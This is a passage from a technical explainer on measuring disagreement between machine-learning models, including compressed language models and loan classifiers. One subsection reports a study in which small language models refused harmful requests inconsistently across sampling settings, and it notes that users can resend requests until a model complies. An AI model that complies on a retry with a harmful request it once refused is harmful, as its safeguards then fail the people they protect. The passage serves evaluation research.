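Two models that approve nearly everyone will agree on most cases even if they have nothing in common. If each approves 90% of applicants at random, both approve 81% and both refuse 1%, so they agree on 82% and disagree on 18%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic published in 1960, measures how far the actual agreement *A* exceeds the agreement *E* expected by chance:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

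With an observed disagreement of 8% and a chance agreement of 82%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both models approved half of applicants instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 8% disagreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one decision is rare. Suppose two fraud detectors each flag 200 of 10,000 transactions and disagree on 300. The disagreement rate is only 3%, but just 50 transactions are on both lists, so each detector misses three quarters of the transactions that the other flags. Kappa is 0.23, which reflects this small overlap better than the disagreement rate does.

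Kappa compares only two models at a time. Singh and colleagues advise against averaging it over many pairs, because errors in the chance correction build up. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two models, but it can be misleadingly low when almost all the answers are the same. Singh and colleagues instead use Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible decisions and an average approval rate *p*, that estimate is *E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

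That change can reverse the impression the figure gives. For the two loan models, *E* falls from 0.82 to 0.18, and AC1 is 0.90 where kappa was 0.56. For the fraud detectors, AC1 is 0.97. Singh and colleagues apply AC1 to many near-copies of one person, where unanimous answers are normal and should score high. In an audit of rare decisions, AC1 would hide the problem the auditor is looking for. A report that gives a chance-corrected figure should therefore name the statistic.

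An audit that reports kappa should also give the disagreement rate without the correction for chance, because kappa alone does not show how many applicants would get different decisions from the two models. Kappa also does not correct for the agreement that comes from both models being right, so it is a poor test of whether they make the same mistakes.

### When the score matters as well as the decision

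All the measures so far compare yes-or-no decisions, which can exaggerate or conceal differences between scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* shows that models with identical decisions can assign conflicting risk estimates, which matters if the bank also uses the score to set an interest rate.

The simplest measures for one person are the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean score. Here are two applicants, five models and a threshold of 0.5:

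| Scores | Conflict ratio | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44, 0.47, 0.49, 0.52, 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.0023 |
| 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.95 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.0132 |

Depending on the model, the first applicant may or may not get a loan, while the second will certainly get one but could pay a very different price for it. Like ambiguity, the range can grow but never shrink as the auditor adds models, whereas the variance stabilizes.

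Rashomon capacity, which Hsu and Calmon introduced, is a more elaborate measure of how far the models' scores spread. Each model's output for a person is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The calculation finds the central list closest to the models' outputs on average, and weights the models so as to make that average distance as large as possible. With distance measured in bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gap between two probability distributions,

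*C* = max over weights *w* of min over centres *q* of Σ *w*ᵢ · KL(*h*ᵢ(*x*) ‖ *q*)

Rashomon capacity = 2^*C*

Here *h*ᵢ(*x*) is model *i*'s list of probabilities for person *x*. The result ranges from 1, when all models give the same probabilities, to the number of classes, when each class has at least one model that is certain of it. It can therefore serve as a rough count of the conflicting answers.

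Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that capacity can look small even when scores vary a lot. Two models that put the chance of repayment at 0.49 and 0.51 have a capacity of about 1.0002. If they put it at 0.2 and 0.8, which most people would call a serious conflict, the capacity is still only 1.21.

The main practical advantage of Rashomon Capacity is that it can be computed from a few models. Hsu and Calmon prove that, for any one person, the number of models needed is at most the number of classes, so two are enough for a decision to approve or deny a loan. They search for these models by adjusting a trained network's weights to push the person's score up or down until the network's accuracy falls below the required level. This method found more disagreement than training 100 networks from different random starting weights.

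For a yes-or-no decision, the range is easier to explain, and an auditor can find it with the same search. Capacity is more useful with many classes because it distinguishes a conflict between two classes from one among five. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting disagreement in both scores and decisions.

Readers also need to check the formulas, because papers use the same name for different measures. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* defines ambiguity as the average range of scores, so an "ambiguity of 0.2" could mean that scores span 20 percentage points on average or that a fifth of people could receive a different decision from another model. The paper also counts a disagreement whenever two scores differ by more than 0.05. By that rule, scores of 0.95 and 0.70 disagree and scores of 0.51 and 0.49 do not, whereas comparing decisions at a threshold of 0.5 would give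 the opposite results. Banerjee and colleagues use "discrepancy" for the share of models that contradict the set's average prediction about one person, which is usually the same as the conflict ratio.

### Counting only harmful flips

Some flips are improvements. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, focus on cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

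harmful flips = (number of cases where the old model is right and the new one is wrong) / *n*

They call this measure relevant churn. They reason that people who work with a model learn when to trust it, and that a new error on a familiar kind of case undermines that trust. Flips from wrong to right are welcome, and flips from one wrong answer to another, which require at least three possible answers, are benign.

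With only two answers, an auditor can calculate harmful flips from figures already to hand. Let *a* be the old model's error rate and *b* the new one's. Harmful and helpful flips add up to *D*, and the harmful ones exceed the helpful ones by *b* − *a*, so

harmful flips = (*D* + *b* − *a*) / 2

If the two models are equally accurate, exactly half the flips are harmful, which is 40 of the 80 in the original loan example. In one COMPAS comparison by Marx and colleagues, the best linear model misclassified 33.4% of held-out people, an alternative misclassified 34.5%, and the two disagreed on 15.1%. Switching to the alternative would therefore have introduced errors for 8.1% of people and corrected existing errors for 7.0%.

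Unlike the disagreement rate, this measure requires knowing the right answers. "Harmful" here means harmful to accuracy, so a flip counts as harmful when the new model approves someone the old one correctly refused, even though the applicant may be glad of the loan. An auditor concerned about lost opportunities should separately count how many approvals became refusals, and how many of those applicants would have repaid.

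### Matching the measure to the audit

| Purpose of the audit | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Find how many decisions an update changes | Disagreement rate (churn) | Approval rates of both models |
| Find how often a rerun of training would change a decision | Average pairwise disagreement | Its spread across people |
| Pick out individual cases for review | Conflict ratio or self-consistency | Number of models and decision threshold |
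| Count everyone who could cite a comparable model in an appeal | Ambiguity | Number of models, search method and tolerance |
| Count people on whom many models dissent | Ambiguity above a conflict threshold | The curve for all thresholds |
| Find the most that one replacement could change | Discrepancy | Search method and tolerance |
| Compare models that make a rare decision | Cohen's kappa | Disagreement rate and overlap of the two lists |
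| Check scores that set a price or a priority | Range or variance; Rashomon capacity for many classes | Disagreement in decisions |
| Protect users who rely on earlier correct answers | Harmful flips | Helpful flips and the source of the right answers |

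## Estimating the disagreement rate and its uncertainty

An auditor estimates the disagreement rate from a sample of cases and a sample of models. A different thousand applicants would include more or fewer borderline cases, and another thirty training runs would produce different models. The auditor must account for these two sources of error separately, because collecting more applicants does not make up for training too few models.

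### Error from the choice of cases

When an auditor compares one pair of models, each case either is a flip or isn't. The disagreement rate is therefore an ordinary proportion, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

*D* ± 1.96 · √(*D*(1 − *D*) / *n*)

If the bank's two models disagree on 8% of 1,000 applicants, the margin is 1.7 percentage points, giving an interval of about 6.3% to 9.7%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. A margin of one point would require about 2,800 applicants, which is feasible because the bank can measure disagreement without knowing who repaid.

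The formula fails when flips are rare. If the auditor finds none, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet two models with a true disagreement rate of 0.3% would produce no flips in 1,000 cases about one time in twenty. An auditor who finds no flips in *n* cases can rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For a bank with a million customers, this means that even after 1,000 cases without a flip, there could be about 3,000 flips among all customers. When there are only a few flips, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is more reliable. For 5 flips in 1,000 cases, it runs from 0.2% to 1.2%.

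Both intervals assume that the cases are independent. If some people applied several times, the predictions for each person's applications will tend to flip together, so the auditor should bootstrap by resampling applicants rather than single applications.

### Error from the choice of models

An interval for one pair describes only those two models. If the auditor wants to know how often a rerun of training would change a decision, the models are a sample too. Thirty models make 435 pairs, and it is tempting to treat these as 435 measurements. But each model belongs to 29 pairs, so one unusual training run shifts 29 of the figures at once. There are only 30 independent draws, and the bootstrap has to respect that:

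1. Draw 30 models with replacement from the 30.
2. Draw *n* cases with replacement from the *n* cases.
3. Average the disagreement over all pairs, skipping any pair that consists of a model and its own copy.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Skipping the copies matters because a model never disagrees with its own copy. If they were kept, one pair in 30 would match a model with its copy, and the average would be about 3% too low. With five models, it would be 20% too low.

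Resampling only the models, and then only the cases, shows which source of error is larger. Amogh Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reported the two errors separately for the accuracy of compressed models, which store their weights less precisely. Compression uses a small sample of text for calibration, and Singh repeated it with five different samples. On a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions, accuracy varied between repetitions by 1.6 to 5.9 times the error that came from the choice of questions, so more questions would hardly have reduced the total error. On a mathematics test of 1,000 problems, the two errors were similar in size.

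In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) used nine chemistry datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a compound is toxic. For each dataset, they trained ten small neural networks on bootstrapped samples and compared all 45 pairs on a fixed set of test molecules. On average, two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of molecules.

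The reported disagreement on one dataset, BACE, is 16.1%, with an interval from 15.6% to 16.7%. The interval comes from resampling the 45 model pairs as if they were independent, so it is probably too narrow even for new training runs. It also treats the 242 test molecules as fixed, and a fresh sample of 242 could plausibly move the disagreement rate by as much as three percentage points either way. The main finding still holds, because even a much wider interval would leave disagreement far above the difference in accuracy.

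### What a few models show about one person

Disagreement rates averaged over many people stabilize quickly as models are added, but the precision of an estimate for one person depends only on the number of models. Suppose that one in ten of the models the bank's training process could produce would decide Maria's application differently from the rest. An audit with ten models would have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of including none of those models, and Maria's case would then look unanimous.

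| Share of possible models that dissent | Looks unanimous with 10 models | With 30 models | With 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If ten models all agree, the true share of models that would disagree with them could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. An auditor needs 29 models to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that disagrees when the true share is 10%, and 299 when it is 1%. If three of ten models refuse Maria, the true share that would refuse her could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the audit can't establish which decision most models would reach. With 30 refusals from 100 models, the range narrows to 22–40%. A bank that tells an applicant their decision was stable should therefore also tell them how many models it tried.

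Ranking people by their risk of a flipped prediction is much easier than measuring each person's risk. Prastalo and Jablonka tested how well a single extra training run could rank molecules. They sorted the test molecules by how much the two models' predictions conflicted and counted how many of the flips fell in the top 30%. Depending on the dataset, the top 30% contained between 48% and 83% of the flips, compared with about 30% for a random selection of the same size. Using all ten runs raised the range to between 58% and 100%. (The paper's list of contributions reports the higher range for one extra run, but its detailed results report it for all ten.) The ten-run range is best read as a ceiling, since the same runs appear to have been used both to rank the molecules and to identify the flips.

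A company that can do only one more training run can thus find a good share of its fragile decisions, though it would still miss 17% to 52% of the flips. The extra run should use a different sample of the data. When Prastalo and Jablonka averaged five networks trained on the same sample, two such averages disagreed hardly less than single networks did on most datasets. When each of the five networks had its own bootstrapped sample, disagreement fell by 40% to 54%. Reusing the same data would therefore have hidden much of the instability, as it did for the decision trees of Frohnapfel and colleagues.

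### Why "no significant difference" does not make two models interchangeable

A developer who replaces a model often reports that accuracy did not change significantly. Suppose the bank tests a new model on 200 past borrowers. Only the old model is right about 15 of them, and only the new model is right about nine, so the new model is three percentage points less accurate. Twenty-four fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 31% of the time, so the difference is not significant. But its 90% confidence interval runs from one point better to seven points worse, so the test is too small to tell whether the replacement is harmless or bad.

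Psychologists also often take a non-significant result to show that there is no difference, a mistake Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. Such a result means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a test can rule out differences large enough to matter. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

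The bank first sets a margin *m*, the largest change in accuracy it would consider unimportant. It then tests two hypotheses, that the new model is worse by *m* or more and that it is better by *m* or more. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it may treat the accuracies as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. With a margin of two points, the bank's interval fails because it reaches seven points.

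### How many cases an equivalence test needs

The bank can work out the required number of cases in advance. Score each case +1 if only the old model is right, −1 if only the new one is, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average score is the difference in accuracy. If the models are truly equally accurate, the variance of a single score is just *p*, the share of cases on which exactly one model is right. With two possible answers, *p* is the disagreement rate. Singh's planning formula is

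*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² · *p* / *m*²

The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equally accurate. For 12% disagreement and a two-point margin,

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 0.12 / 0.02² ≈ 1,855

This number is too low for its stated purpose. When two models are equally accurate, an unlucky sample can make either one look better, and the test fails in both cases. The formula allows a 20% chance of failure on one side, which makes 40% in total, so 1,855 cases give a pass only about 60% of the time. The formula in Lakens splits the 20% between the two sides, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the requirement to about 2,570. Here are the corrected requirements for other values:

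| Disagreement | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 480 |
| 8% | 6,850 | 1,710 | 760 |
| 12% | 10,280 | 2,570 | 1,140 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 1,900 |

All of these assume that the true difference is zero. If the new model is really one point worse, showing that it is within two points takes about 7,400 cases at 12% disagreement, because the true difference is only one point from the two-point limit.

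Testing both models on the same cases requires far fewer cases than using separate samples, because cases that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the variance. By Singh's formula, a shared sample needs 1,855 cases, while two separate samples would need 7,722 each. The number needed also depends on how often the models disagree rather than on how hard the test is. Compressed models typically changed between right and wrong on 14.0% of questions in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, but on only 4.8% in GPQA, a harder science test, so MMLU needs almost three times as many questions.

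Passing the test shows only that the two accuracies are close. Models that disagree on 12% of cases will usually pass if they are equally accurate and the test set is large enough. An auditor who cares about individual decisions should also set a limit on the disagreement rate and check that the whole confidence interval for that rate lies below it.

### What accuracy hides when developers compress a model

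Compression is a good test of these ideas because developers routinely call compressed models "near-lossless". Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public evaluation records, each between a compressed language model and its original on one task. The originals ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the median comparison, accuracy changed by 2.2 percentage points, while 12.0% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The 12.0% excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, so the full disagreement rate was higher.

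In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. The most extreme case was a 2023 model tested on 198 geography questions, where compression made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct. A model card could truthfully report no change in accuracy, even though about a third of the answers had changed between right and wrong. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a short test. Across the 145 comparisons, the typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%.

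Newer compression methods change fewer answers. The median share of changed answers fell from 13.7% among compressed models that volunteers had made from 2023-era models to 4.8% among one company's later releases. The change in accuracy shrank by almost the same factor, so the share of changed answers stayed at about five times the change in accuracy. These figures come from comparisons that people happened to publish, so they don't represent compressed models in general.

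Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin set in advance, or with the models' answers to individual questions on the tasks the claim was about. Five included too little information to assess. Of the other eleven, ten were based on comfortably enough questions for a two-point margin, and one was borderline. The problem was therefore mostly poor reporting, because outsiders could not count the flips or run a paired test without the individual answers. Singh points out that these answers would fit in a file of a few megabytes for a typical benchmark.

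The accuracy figure is even less informative when a developer chooses between two compressed versions. In a controlled experiment, Singh applied two popular compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, to four models and tested each on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For one model, the two versions scored 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 GSM8K problems, yet on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the better method depended on which of five calibration samples was used. Averaging over the five samples helped. When Singh resampled both calibration samples and questions, the method with the higher average stayed ahead more than 95% of the time in six of the eight combinations. Five samples are few, though, and Singh does not claim that they would be enough elsewhere.

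### The noise floor

Even a single fixed model can make different decisions on the same inputs from one run to the next. The rate at which this happens is the model's noise floor. An auditor who ignores it will blame retraining or compression for flips that would have happened anyway.

For the bank's classifier the floor is close to zero, because the same application produces the same score. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Together they make up the total variance of a test score. An evaluator can measure the prediction noise by asking the same question again.

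An auditor can take the noise floor out of a comparison between two models. Suppose model A approves a case with probability *p* on each run, and model B with probability *q*. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A run of A and a run of B disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two floors leaves

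*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*)²

If model A approves someone 90% of the time and model B 70%, they disagree in 34% of comparisons. A disagrees with itself in 18% of repeated comparisons and B in 42%, an average of 30%, so the difference between the models accounts for the remaining 4 percentage points. The same subtraction works for averages over many cases. If two versions of a model disagree on 6% of cases and each disagrees with itself on 5%, the update accounts for 1 percentage point.

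### When only the arithmetic changes

Even a model with no random choices can give different results on different machines, because computers round numbers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how much this matters for fairness audits. They kept the trained models, records, decision thresholds and audit code the same. The models predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. They included logistic regression, a small neural network, decision trees and two language models (4 billion and 24 billion parameters) that read each record as text and chose between two labels.

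In the first part, they changed only how the processors carried out the calculations. In the second, they used settings that companies choose to make models cheaper to run, which can also round the weights and change the software. These are the results for the language models on one type of graphics processor:

| Setting | 4B model: changed decisions out of 204,204 | 24B model: out of 89,133 |
|---|---|---|
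| Strict 32-bit arithmetic | 0 | (reference) |
| TF32, a faster mode with coarser rounding | 41 (0.02%) | 23 (0.03%) |
| 16-bit, standard software | 586 (0.29%) | 580 (0.65%) |
| 16-bit, vLLM serving software | 448 (0.22%) | 479 (0.54%) |
| 8-bit, vLLM serving software | 3,654 (1.8%) | 3,059 (3.4%) |

Repeating a setting reproduced every decision, except in a third run of the larger model with 16-bit vLLM, which changed four. The few decisions that flipped under TF32 were all very close to the threshold, but whose decisions flipped depended on the hardware. A second type of processor flipped 39 of the smaller model's decisions, only 22 of which were among the 41 that the first processor flipped.

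None of the arithmetic-only changes altered a verdict in the audits Zhang and Chu had planned. In a later check that weighted people to represent the population, one such change altered a verdict by moving the gap in selection rates between men and women from 4.999 to 5.01 percentage points, past the five-point limit Zhang and Chu had set.

The settings that use fewer computing resources changed eight pass-or-fail verdicts. The clearest case is the larger model's employment audit. Under strict arithmetic, the model's selection rates for men and women differed by 5.7 points, so it failed. With 8-bit serving, the gap was 4.2 points and the model passed. But the 8-bit version also classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version's gap was 5.4 points and it failed too. 8-bit serving had mostly shifted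 scores upwards and had not clearly made the model fairer.

No setting changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that compares each group's selection rate with the highest one. At the planned thresholds, every pass-or-fail verdict that did change had a confidence interval that included the limit, so a different sample of people could also have reversed it. However, at one threshold that Zhang and Chu tried afterwards, 8-bit serving reversed a verdict whose interval excluded the limit.

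Retraining the small neural network with a new seed had a much larger effect, changing between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions, depending on the task. Differences in arithmetic alone changed at most 0.04%, and the settings that reduce computation changed at most 1.1%. Rounding differences during training can accumulate and produce a different model, which may explain why the networks trained by Bhojanapalli and colleagues disagreed on 3.7% of images even with every random choice fixed. In a finished model, the same differences rarely move a score across the threshold. For an audit of a simple classifier, the floor is therefore low enough to ignore, provided the auditor tests the version and settings in service.

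### When a language model writes an answer

The floor is much higher when a model writes free text that must then be judged. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, under 20 sampling settings. The settings combined four temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is, with five seeds, which fix that random choice and not anything in training. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 32% of the requests, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

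That figure resembles ambiguity, since one differing answer out of 20 is enough for a request to count. Two answers picked at random differ far less often. With a second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, 27.3% of requests had mixed labels, but on average 94.4% of the answers to a request shared the most common label, so two random answers to the same request got different labels at most about 11% of the time. The 27.3% rate matters for a user who can resend a request until the model complies, and the lower rate matters for an evaluator who asks once.

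Three newer or similar models gave comparable results with the second judge. Labels were mixed for 26.3% of requests with Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.7% with Qwen 3 8B and 18.4% with Gemma 3 12B. These models and Llama 3.1 8B are all small, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models are more consistent. Among five answers from Llama 3.1 8B at the same temperature, the share of requests with mixed labels rose from 5.1% at the lowest setting to 23.6% at the highest.

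A model can give different answers to the same request even at the lowest temperature setting, where it always takes the most probable word. All five answers matched exactly for only 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen suspects that rounding on the graphics processors causes the differences. Zhang and Chu found almost no effect of rounding, probably because their models produced only one score per record, whereas one different word in a long answer can change everything the model writes after it.

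Larsen also estimated how many answers an evaluator should collect. Across all temperatures, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of the 20 answers for 92.5% of requests, three answers for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. A single answer matched for 98.7% of requests at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the smaller samples came from the same 20 answers.

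### How much of the noise comes from the judge

Some of these mixed labels are due to the judge. Changing only the judge lowered the figure for Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 27.3%. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.62. When Larsen kept only the answers they agreed on, the share of requests with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, averaged over two models. Larsen notes that this 9.3-point difference is not an estimate of judge error. Judges disagree most about borderline answers, so the filter also removes real changes in behaviour, and it keeps any mistakes that both judges make.

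Comparing labels on character-for-character identical answers is a cleaner test, because any difference must come from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 0.44% of such pairs differently for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama, that rate would produce a stray label on at most about 4% of requests over 20 answers, which is small compared with 27.3%. For Qwen, the judge could account for much more. At the lowest temperature, it was the sole cause of at least 9 of the 81 mixed results. Judges may also be less consistent on answers that vary, so neither figure is an upper limit on the judge's share.

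The apparent instability also depends on how an evaluator labels partial help. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels when compliance, partial help and refusal were separate categories. Counting partial help as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%, less than half the three-category rate.

Simple scoring rules can cause larger errors than an inconsistent judge. Singh found that an experiment on compressed models had reported 23.2% accuracy on GSM8K for an uncompressed model because the scoring program rejected answers with a dollar sign before the number. Under a more flexible rule, the same outputs scored 56.6%. If an auditor had scored an old model with one rule and its replacement with the other, the difference in rules would have looked like a large change in the model.

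An auditor can guard against both problems by storing every answer. Scoring the stored answers twice with the same judge gives the judge's own noise floor without requiring new answers. Running the unchanged model again and scoring its new answers gives the combined noise floor of the model and judge, which is the floor to subtract before attributing any disagreement to an update.

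## What disagreement says about error

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the disagreement rate matched the error rate, the bank could use disagreement between models to estimate how often its own model is wrong about those applicants. The two rates are close for some neural networks. Both were about 8% for the image classifiers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained.

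### How closely the two rates match

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained two classifiers of the same type to fit separate sets of examples perfectly, then compared their answers on new cases. The share of cases on which the two agreed was close to the share that each got right. This was roughly true of neural networks, of decision trees on 92 standard datasets, and even of models that made many mistakes. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee such a match, since two equally accurate models can disagree at any rate from zero to twice their error rate.

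Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the match nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same examples. In one test, they trained 100 networks for each of four comparisons, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for training:

| What differed between the networks | Average error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
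| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When both models were trained on the same images, disagreement was about a tenth lower than error. In wider tests of such pairs, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

### Why the rates can be equal

For a yes-or-no decision, the explanation starts with a large number of models from the same training process. We group the applicants by *q*, the share of models that approve them, and assume that the same share *q* of each group would repay. Of the applicants whom 70% of models approve, for example, 70 in every 100 would repay.

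Two randomly chosen models disagree about someone in the group if the first approves and the second refuses, or the reverse:

disagreement = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 0.42 at *q* = 0.7

A randomly chosen model can make two kinds of mistake. It can refuse one of the good borrowers, who make up a share *q* of the group, or approve one of the bad ones:

error = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 0.42 at *q* = 0.7

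Since the two rates are equal in every group, they are also equal across all applicants. This result assumes that the models are jointly calibrated, meaning that an answer with a share *q* of the votes is right a share *q* of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove the result for any number of classes. They also show that average error and average disagreement differ by at most their measure of calibration error. In the four comparisons above, that limit was three to four times the actual gap.

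If a share *r* of the group would repay instead of *q*, the two rates separate:

error − disagreement = (*q* − *r*)(2*q* − 1)

When 70% of models approve but only half of the applicants would repay, the error rate is 50% and disagreement is still 42%. When all the models approve, disagreement is zero and the error rate is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of applicants who would repay, so disagreement reveals none of the mistakes.

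Disagreement is a seriously limited measure of error for the simple models that many lenders use. A standard linear model has a single best solution, so retraining it with a new seed barely changes its predictions, however often they are wrong. Marx and colleagues compared two linear models that differed more, using held-out COMPAS data. The two disagreed on less than half as many people as either got wrong, so an auditor who used disagreement to estimate error would have missed more than half of the mistakes.

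Even perfect calibration would not give one person's risk of error. In the 70% group, a good borrower has a 30% chance of a wrong decision and a bad borrower has a 70% chance, so the 42% average applies to neither. Nakkiran and Bansal checked individual test cases and also found that the match holds only on average.

### Why checking the assumption takes labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. To check whether the models are calibrated on a new population, an auditor needs the right answers for that population, and with those the auditor could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest calibration may be a safe assumption when new cases resemble the training data. A bank's refused applicants probably don't, because the bank refused them for being different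 from the people it approved. The method would be most useful for these refused applicants, but the bank can check calibration only among approved ones.

Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on other CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which includes photographs from another source. On both, calibration worsened as they included cases with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Yet the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement may therefore still show which batches of cases contain more errors, but the calibration measures don't explain why this works or when it will stop working.

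Jiang and colleagues got mixed results on unfamiliar data. They trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others. For networks that had already learned from a large image collection, error and disagreement roughly matched in most combinations of styles, but not when the networks trained on photographs and then classified cartoons or sketches. A bank entering a new market should therefore pay for some labels to measure error directly. It could then monitor disagreement, which needs no labels, for signs that something has changed.

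### Is variation between training runs harmless?

*Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023) also uses calibration to argue that variation between runs of neural network training is "harmless and inevitable".

Disagreement between models trained with different random seeds is arguably harmless because the models are almost equally accurate. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. Its average accuracy was 94.42%, but the best runs exceeded 95%. To test whether those runs were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points between runs.

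Luck averages out because a network's mistakes on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two results were independent, 21.97% would be expected to get both right, and 21.83% did.

Disagreement is "inevitable" because calibrated models that make mistakes must disagree. If every run gave the same answers and some were wrong, the models would not be calibrated, because calibration requires unanimous answers to always be right. For a two-way decision, Jordan shows that the variance of measured accuracy between runs is about *a*/(2*n*), where *a* is the error rate and *n* the number of test cases. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 test applicants, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. The measured accuracy of two equally good runs would differ by more than a point about a third of the time, so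 a bank gains little by retraining until it finds a high-scoring seed.

Very small changes can produce this variation. When Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001, the two resulting networks disagreed on 5.14% of images after long training, compared with 5.19% for two different seeds. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny changes early in training reliably make runs diverge, but found that the effect fades rapidly the later the change is made. Runs that share their early training should therefore diverge less.

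Jordan's argument should reassure a developer who fears having picked a bad seed, but it does not resolve the complaint of an applicant whose decision flips. The independence of errors strengthens that complaint, because the seed works much like a separate coin toss for each contested case. Since the models are equally accurate, the applicant cannot object that the bank chose a worse one, but the problem of justification that Black and colleagues raised remains.

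A bank can avoid this variation by using a linear model, though the model may make the same mistakes every time. It can also average many networks, which reduces the influence of any one seed. A bank that relies on a single network has therefore chosen a procedure in which chance affects its decisions.

Jordan also found two exceptions to "harmless". The first is unstable training, which can make accuracy vary substantially between runs. For BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 2.08 points between runs of further training on one task, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version. The second is unfamiliar data, on which accuracy varies more. Networks trained on ordinary photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan called this second exception a caveat to the paper's title, and the final version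 has a more neutral title, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*. If a bank's applicants have changed since it collected its training data, some seeds may really produce better models than others.

### When models agree and are wrong

Agreement also does not prove that an answer is right. The two loan models from the opening example agree on 920 applicants and are both wrong on 60 of them, or 6.5%. Reviewing only the 80 disputed applications would miss all 60 of these errors.

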